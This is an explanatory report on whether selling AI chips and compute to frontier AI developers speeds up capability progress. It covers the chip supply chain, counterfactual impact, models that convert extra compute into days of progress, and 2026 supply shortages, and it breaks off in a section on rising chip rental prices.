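# Does selling AI chips and computing power speed up frontier AI? Supply, substitution and the ethics of sales work

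## What is sold, who buys it, and what "counterfactual" means

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use hundreds of thousands of these chips. Some own chips or use those of a parent company, and others rent them from cloud companies. The computing power they get either way is usually called compute.

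Compute is one of the main inputs to AI development, so people who worry about the pace of AI progress may ask whether companies that sell compute speed up that progress, and whether their salespeople bear part of the responsibility. Both questions depend on what would have happened without the sale. That is hard to know because chips are scarce, a refused buyer can try another seller, and a seller who refuses one buyer usually has others waiting.

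### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC is a foundry, a firm that fabricates chips to other companies' designs. Nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, builds.

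The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory and ship it to TSMC, which combines it with the processor in one package using a technique called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, and wafers, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023. A server maker may then build the finished chip into a machine, and the owner installs the machine in a data centre, which can take weeks or months. At full load, the chip draws about 1,000 watts.

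Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium follow much the same route, except that Google and Amazon also work with outside chip companies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data, Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, while Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's own chip designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same supply of wafers, packaging and memory. Huawei is the exception among the large designers. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

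Chips differ widely in power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, instead uses H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs are therefore about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This compares only peak rates on paper, and Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in memory and software, so an H100-equivalent from one maker may do more useful work than one from another.

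By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of them and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, mainly with TPUs for its own data centres. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a second-hand chart that also uses H100-equivalents as its unit, shows a similar pattern for sales in the last quarter of 2025 alone: Nvidia 2.96 million (65.5%), Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

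These shares are nearly a year old. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Over roughly the same months, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110% on a year earlier. Google's share may well have risen, but we can't calculate it from these figures because one measures compute and the other measures revenue.

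### The sellers and the buyers

Chip designers sell hardware. Nvidia and AMD have always sold to outside customers. Google long used its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud, but that is changing. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

Large cloud companies buy chips or design their own, then rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three biggest, and Oracle also rents out most of its AI chips. These four and Meta, which has no cloud business, are the American "hyperscalers", named for the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's figures show that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents.

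Specialised GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", do little besides rent out AI chips (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia designs). CoreWeave, a prominent neocloud, is one of OpenAI's main suppliers. Hyperscalers are still Nvidia's largest group of customers, accounting for $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that revenue from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises had grown by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, compared with 71% growth for hyperscalers.

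Some AI developers also rent out spare capacity. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, trains its own frontier models and competes with Anthropic, but in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The supplier information comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

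| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented capacity |
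| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide at that date, if chips take three months to install, so the five developers used somewhat under two-fifths of the total. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and to image generation, biology and robotics. This split is unlikely to last, because OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock has tripled, and Anthropic is probably growing faster than OpenAI. For now, though, the next customer in line for a batch of chips may not be a frontier developer, which matters a great deal for the effect of refusing a sale.

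OpenAI and Anthropic may not remain tenants either. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects them to run their own data centres in the long term.

The roles overlap, so the same chip can be counted more than once. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. One chip can therefore be part of Nvidia's sale to a neocloud, the neocloud's lease to Microsoft, and Microsoft's contract with a developer. Three sales teams can each count that chip as theirs, although together they supply the developer with only one.

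### Contribution, correlation and counterfactual impact

The counterfactual impact of an act is the difference between what happens if somebody does it and what would have happened otherwise:

impact = outcome with the act − outcome without the act

The outcome can be anything of interest, such as the amount of compute that frontier developers hold next year or the date on which some model reaches a given level of ability. Most mistakes come from the last term, the world without the sale. In that world, the seller said no and everyone else then did whatever they would have done next, which is different from the actual world with the chips removed.

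Suppose a shop has the last ten tickets to a concert, and each of the twenty people in the queue wants all ten for a party of friends. Ana is at the front and buys them, and her party fills the ten seats. The shop's sale made a causal contribution to their being there, meaning that it was one of the steps that led to that result.

If the shop had refused Ana, though, Ben, who was second in line, would have bought the tickets. The sale therefore has no counterfactual impact on the size of the audience, but it determines who sits in all ten seats. If Ana's friends throw bottles and Ben's do not, the sale made the evening worse, even though the hall would have been just as full without it. Likewise, selling chips to a frontier developer can leave the world's total compute unchanged and still raise the amount in frontier developers' hands, if the next buyer in line is, for instance, a social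 network that would use them to rank advertisements. If the next buyer is another frontier developer, the sale mostly affects which of the two gets ahead.

Correlation is weaker than either. Over many evenings, the hall might be fullest when the shop sells most, even if the shop made no difference to attendance, because a popular band increases both. The same caution applies to AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and its models improved greatly over the same period. Compute probably helped to improve the models, but better models also bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed for more capacity with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. The correlation between compute and model quality doesn't show how much each contributed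 to the other.

Substitution and displacement can both reduce the impact of a chip sale. Substitution happens when a buyer refused by one seller gets its compute from another. Displacement happens when selling chips to one buyer leaves fewer for others. A sale's additionality is the net amount it adds to frontier developers' compute after accounting for both. Delays also matter, because a developer that needs six months to replace a refused order loses the use of those chips for that time, even if it ends up with just as many.

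Unlike shares of credit, counterfactual impacts need not add up to 100%. If ASML and TSMC were each irreplaceable, each would have an impact equal to the whole supply of leading-edge chips, and their impacts would add up to 200%. If twenty shops had each been ready to sell the same ten tickets, no single shop would have affected attendance, so their impacts would add up to zero even though every ticket was sold. A counterfactual impact measures what changes if one party acts differently and the others respond, so it is a poor guide to each party's share of the credit or blame.

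### Four levels of the question

The "act" in the definition can be large or small, and the answer changes with its size. Arguments about AI chips tend to slide between four levels:

1. The whole industry stops selling. No seller remains to take over, so substitution disappears. Since the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, a complete halt at the start of that year would have left about a third of the compute that existed at the end of it. Developers would still have had their existing chips, and could have gone on training models with them.

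2. One company stops. The effect depends on its size and on whether rivals can use what it leaves behind. If Nvidia withdrew, some two-thirds of new computing capacity would go missing at first. The wafers, packaging lines and memory would still exist, however, and Google, AMD and Amazon would want them. If a neocloud withdrew, Nvidia could ship the same chips to a different cloud, probably with far less disruption.

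3. One deal is refused. Colossus 1 comes to about a quarter of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so a refusal by SpaceXAI would have hurt Anthropic. But SpaceXAI could have trained its own models on the chips or found another tenant. The loss to frontier developers as a group might have been small.

4. One employee declines the job. The company hires the next candidate, who may close most of the same deals. How many depends on the person's replaceability, the degree to which somebody else would do the same work with the same results.

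Each level suits a different decision-maker. A government that can ban sales needs to know the effect of the whole industry, a board of directors the effect of its company, a manager with a contract to sign the effect of that deal, and a job applicant the effect of one hire. The effect at one level can't be found by dividing the effect at another. Dividing the industry's total effect by the number of its salespeople gives an average, whereas what changes when one of them leaves is a marginal effect. With a long queue, the marginal effect can be close to zero while the average is large. So a particular salesperson may not be speeding up AI even though AI needs chips, and chip sales can still affect AI even if every salesperson is replaceable.

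### The chain of questions

The claim that a person should not sell compute to frontier developers, because doing so speeds up AI, depends on the answers to four questions, in this order:

1. Does more compute make AI capabilities advance faster, and by how much?
2. Does the sale add to frontier developers' compute, or only move it from one of them to another?
3. Is faster progress bad?
4. Does the counterfactual settle what the person should do?

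A sale's effect on the speed of progress is the product of the answers to questions 1 and 2. If the compute sold would bring a capability forward by ten days if all of it were additional, and only a tenth of it is, the sale brings the capability forward by about one day. If either answer is zero, the sale doesn't speed up progress, and it hardly matters for this sale whether faster progress is harmful. Question 3 determines whether the effect counts for or against the sale, so somebody who thinks that faster progress does more good than harm should count a large effect in its favour.

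Question 4 is an ethical question, which data on chip shipments cannot answer. Many people believe that it can be wrong to help with a harmful project even if someone else would do it instead, and that a person who knowingly helps is complicit. If they are right, a sale may be objectionable even if it has no counterfactual impact. Some sales that do have an impact may also be permissible, if the harm is slight or uncertain enough and the seller has good reasons to make them.

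## How much extra compute speeds up capability progress

A frontier developer uses compute for final training runs, research experiments and inference. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Research experiments come before it and include smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, and training whole models that the company never releases. Final runs and experiments improve the next model directly, while inference mainly brings in money to pay for more compute later. The effect of a chip sale on capabilities depends partly on which of these uses the chips go to.

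### What developers do with their compute, and what they cut

Final training runs take a small share of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Three companies are a small sample, but anyone who judges a developer's research compute by its largest training run will miss most of it. For example, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while Epoch AI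 estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a large share of their compute for inference, which means running models for users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving users in 2024, but split it roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Based on Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

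In the spring of 2026 demand for computing power exceeded supply, and the visible cuts were to users' access. On 26 March Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. About 7% of users would notice, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that in April Anthropic's service was down for around 30 minutes a day and Microsoft-owned GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its programming assistant.

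OpenAI went further and announced on 24 March that it would close Sora, its video app, which was using a significant amount of compute according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Compute can't have been the only reason, since downloads had fallen by 45% by January and the company wanted to narrow its focus. But OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute in its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) printed. It kept the research team, which now works on simulating the physical world for robotics.

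New capacity also went to users first. When Anthropic rented SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, and stopped lowering them at peak hours. It also raised the limits for companies that build on its models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* described the deal mainly as a benefit to subscribers.

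If a developer protects its research compute and lets users absorb the shortage, the next chip will mostly shorten queues. That weakens the link between a sale and faster progress, though probably not by much. Chips that take over inference can free others for experiments. Outsiders can see usage limits but not researchers' quotas, and Axios reported that every frontier company was short of processing power for research as well as for products. Turning customers away also loses revenue that would have bought compute the following year. Epoch AI expects that a lasting shortage would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones, which would let developers earn more from each chip they use for inference.

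### A model of compute and time horizon

Estimating the effect requires a measure of capability and a theory of what improves it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures capability by time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how that trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

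They start with two equations. The first relates the time horizon Y to training compute C and the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is called effective compute. Doubling the efficiency of a developer's methods has the same effect as doubling its training compute. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and comes from the economics of innovation:

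dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that goes into experiments. A larger λ means that more experiments speed up discovery by more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiments expand quickly, that ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, but the improvement uses up easy ideas and pulls the ratio back down. The two forces balance when

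growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

At the rate compute has been growing, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the system gets halfway to this balance in a matter of months.

Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the research budget, they grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into

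growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Both growth rates in this formula were steady from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been steady too. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these figures, doubling training compute alone would make the time horizon about 37% longer. Permanently doubling the whole research budget would make it about 85% longer once algorithms catch up, and nearly half of that effect comes from experiments.

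Checking that ε is constant requires models that differ in compute but use the same algorithms. The paper uses two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. It plots the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute, then fits one slope to all 30 points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The common slope explains 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels. Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently at some sizes. Correcting for this raises the figure to 94.9%.

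That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The line also flattens a little at the top, which may mean diminishing returns to compute. More importantly, a test that holds algorithms constant can support only the first equation, not the claim that algorithms improve because of experimental compute. The historical trend doesn't establish that claim either, because compute, staff and revenue all grew roughly exponentially over the same years, and any of them would fit a line that straight.

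In a version of the analysis where researchers matter as well as chips, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 1.6 times a year.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend predicts. More distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. If returns to compute are diminishing, the delays are longer, and the delay for a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

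Two of these inputs are now out of date. OpenAI's projections date from September 2025, and its plans have since grown. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and it reportedly expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, also estimates that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. In the model, both changes shorten the delays, because more milestones will have passed before any slowdown starts.

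The faster doubling doesn't fit the model well, however. Under strict proportionality, compute growth should also have more than doubled, but OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling each year, so something else must have contributed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from training techniques applied after a model's initial training, and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. Both use compute, but the proportionality model doesn't account for them separately, and compute used on answers counts as inference. The proportionality result seems to describe 2019 to 2024 more reliably than the last two years.

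### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Compute's role is most in doubt for progress in algorithms, which accounts for a lot of the total. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives three yearly growth factors, which are about 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. Their product is about 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth. If algorithms would improve just as fast without any new chips, a chip seller has no influence over nearly half of the progress.

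The factor of 3 is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 from time horizons, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of about 6, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the weakened version needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for those they couldn't test raised the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

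Scale explains much of the difference. The Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain from switching to the Transformer was a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text also mattered more at larger scale, and was worth a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year. A developer that trained only very small models would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 from the same decade of ideas.

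On this account, some of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute, because the best methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. That favours Whitfill and colleagues' view. But the result is extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and frontier models have many thousands of times more. The result also depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled, which few people have studied. And the analysis stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, which by one estimate was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

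*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the original papers to estimate how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting each research group to eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would capping total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, concluded that compute caps alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

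His count leaves out failed experiments, whatever the leading companies keep secret, and often the later work that showed an idea still held up at scale. These omissions make innovation seem to need less compute than it does. But researchers under a cap would have used compute more sparingly, so some of the half of innovations that the cap excludes might have appeared anyway. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If hardware needs continue their own trend, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

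The history of the Transformer reconciles some of this. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight GPUs, so Barnett's cap would hardly have affected them. The Transformer was already much more efficient than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at roughly 77 times for 2017 training budgets, and the other estimates they cite range from 20 to 60 times. By the budgets of 2023 it had grown to 352 times. An eight-chip limit would therefore have permitted the invention and much of the efficiency gain, but not the further gain from larger training runs, for which frontier developers need many chips. Chinese developers with little compute can also skip some experiments by learning from papers, rumours and the output of frontier models which methods are worth trying.

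If a developer already has a million H100-equivalents, its researchers can usually try a new idea without 1% more compute. The extra 1% lets them run a few more trials in parallel and a few more checks at large scale. That helps, but the benefit could well be smaller than one would estimate by assuming that discovery depends only on compute.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

The dispute grows when AI systems do the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms sooner. If that loop is strong enough, progress could speed up with no new hardware. People in the field call this a software-only singularity or, more modestly, a software-only acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model excludes this possibility by assumption, because its equation for A includes no labour, human or artificial.

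The version of the model with labour gives a rough idea of what it would take. It replaces E^λ with (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ, where L is research labour and α, the weight of labour relative to compute, is about 0.67 according to earlier work on OpenAI. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and L grows in proportion to A, because doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), which rises over time only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. With the values above, α × λ/β is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so the loop gradually slows unless somebody adds chips.

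This calculation is fragile, partly because both numbers describe one company's human researchers. AI researchers might become more skilled as well as more numerous, and if effective labour grew faster than about the 1.6th power of A, the loop would sustain itself. The formula also assumes that labour can always replace compute, though each further unit of compute takes more labour to replace. If experiments need some minimum amount of compute, extra researchers will eventually have to wait for chips.

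Both views have some support. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list needed almost no computation to validate because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them still took a lot of hardware for a short time. Good researchers can also design smaller experiments and abandon hopeless ones early, and AI systems might do this better than people. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Even a large number of researchers could then miss the best ideas if they had few chips. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, still has the leading company spending 35% of its compute on experiments.

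More recent work has not resolved the matter. Genewein and colleagues accept that recursive improvement could in principle keep raising the growth rate. They expect frictions to slow the process long before it runs away, but they don't know at what point, partly because researchers have only just begun to automate AI research. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research.

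Chips would still be valuable to developers in a strong software loop. The AI systems doing the research would run on chips, so a developer could quickly switch compute from serving customers to research, and a developer with more compute would start the loop with more AI researchers. But the effect of a sale, measured in days, would shrink. If progress ran several times faster, the same head start in compute would take proportionally less time to make up.

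### From extra compute to days

Later estimates need a way to turn an amount of compute into an amount of time. Suppose that developers' compute grows by a factor G each year, and that a sale increases it by a fraction x. They now have the compute that they would otherwise have had τ years later, where

G^τ = 1 + x, and so τ = ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

If compute drives both training and algorithms, as in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, every capability that depends on compute arrives τ years early once algorithms have adjusted. The conversion doesn't depend on the function F, so it holds even if returns to compute are diminishing and doesn't require strict proportionality.

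This estimate uses G = 2.6 because Epoch AI found that worldwide AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to late 2026. With x = 1%, τ is 0.00995 / 0.9555, or about 0.0104 years (3.8 days). One percent of the compute that the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 was about 61,000 H100-equivalents.

The lead shrinks as total compute grows. A year later total compute has grown by a factor of 2.6, so the same chips add only 0.38%, for a lead of about 1.5 days. After two years the lead is about 0.6 days. A single sale therefore brings forward the next generation of models by more than the one after it. To keep the lead at 3.8 days, the seller would have to keep developers' compute 1% higher every year, which takes larger and larger sales.

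Worldwide growth is only a stand-in for the growth of frontier developers' compute, which has recently been faster. Using OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth instead would reduce the gain to 2.6 days. But developers can't outgrow the world's supply indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand it a third faster than everyone else. Within five years they use about 80% of it, and after that they can't grow much faster than the world's supply. The worldwide rate can also change. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that sellers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

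Each sale matters more when compute grows more slowly. If spending on chips levelled off and compute grew only as fast as hardware improves, by about 1.5 times a year, an extra 1% of compute would be worth 9 days. The table shows how the result depends on G and on what drives algorithms. The row with research staff uses Whitfill and colleagues' figures for OpenAI.

| Assumption | Time gained from 1% more compute |
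|---|---|
| Compute drives all progress and grows 2.6 times a year | 3.8 days |
| The same growth, but research staff also drive algorithms | 3.1 days |
| The same growth, but algorithms improve 3 times a year whatever happens to compute | 1.8 days |
| Compute drives all progress and grows 4 times a year | 2.6 days |
| Compute drives all progress and grows 1.5 times a year | 9.0 days |

Among the rows with 2.6-fold growth, 3.8 days is the highest figure because it attributes all progress to compute. The true value at that growth rate is more likely to be between 2 and 3.5 days, since researchers came up with many of the important ideas using little compute. Still, 3.8 days is a convenient figure for later calculations, as long as it is treated as a generous estimate of compute's effect.

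All these figures assume that developers divide the extra chips among training, experiments and inference in the same proportions as their existing chips. If a developer uses all the extra chips to relax its usage limits, the immediate gain is close to zero, and any speed-up has to come later, through revenue. If it uses them all for research, the gain is larger than the table shows. When half of all compute already goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, adding 1% to the total in this way increases research compute by 2%, and the gain rises from 3.8 days to about 7.6. The figures also assume that developers run the chips, which they may not do during a deliberate pause in training.

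## Whether one more sale adds chips when supply is short

The estimate of 3.8 days assumes that frontier developers end up with 1% more compute. A sale could do that by leading manufacturers to make more chips, or by leaving another buyer with fewer. Making more chips within a year or two is hard, however good the salespeople are, because the factories that limit output take longer than that to build.

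### Why output hardly responds to orders

Output is still growing fast. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 JPMorgan estimated shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. But manufacturers' earlier investments determined most of that growth, and this year's orders can change it only a little.

TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already begun, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so that lower spending limited what they could make in 2026. The manufacturers had reason to be cautious. During the pandemic shortage, customers ordered the same chips twice to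 be safe, and the factories that expanded to meet those orders later stood partly idle. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

A working AI chip needs a processor, memory, packaging and a data centre with electricity. The scarcest of the four sets the total:

working chips = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount each chip needs)

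More of any other input adds nothing until the scarcest one expands.

**Logic wafers**, the silicon discs that TSMC cuts into processors, were not the main limit on chip supply in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output that year, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. This became harder when the newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU, moved onto TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines. According to CNAS, those lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100% from late 2025, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Customers have booked the next-generation 2-nanometre lines through 2028.

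High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so making more of it means making much less ordinary memory. Memory makers have been shifting production to it. In Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), a Samsung executive expects high-bandwidth memory to reach nearly 30% of all working-memory production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. Hindustan Times reported that all three large makers had sold most of their 2026 supply by the spring. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

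**Packaging** capacity has grown fastest. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. By the spring of 2026 the shortage was easing, though it had reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million. In October capacity was tight again. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Some of the tools for that expansion now take eight months to arrive, instead of three to six. Even if TSMC hits the target, the extra packaging lines will need wafers and memory to package.

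A shortage of powered data centres was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS. Packaging and memory already restricted how many chips manufacturers could make in those years, but many buyers were short of electricity to run them. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. By February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that chips were the bottleneck again. In the spring, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, told Hindustan Times that there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction.

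Power could become the limit again. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, by one count. TSMC has sent specialists to the United States to check whether the buildings and electricity will be ready, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). The article also cites a June report that developers had begun work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Selling another chip to a buyer who has nowhere to plug it in adds no compute. In that case, the company that rents out powered space has more influence than the one that sells chips.

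Supply can grow somewhat even within a year. TSMC can run its machines harder, and AI companies can take wafers and memory from consumer electronics. CNAS cites forecasts that the memory shortage will shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that orders were spilling over to other foundries and packaging firms. One more order therefore probably increases supply slightly, unless manufacturers are turning orders away.

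### Signs of the shortage

AI chip rents normally fall as newer models arrive, but in 2026 they rose, even for old chips. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost around 30% more to rent in the spring of 2026 than in November 2025. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the price tracker Ornn.

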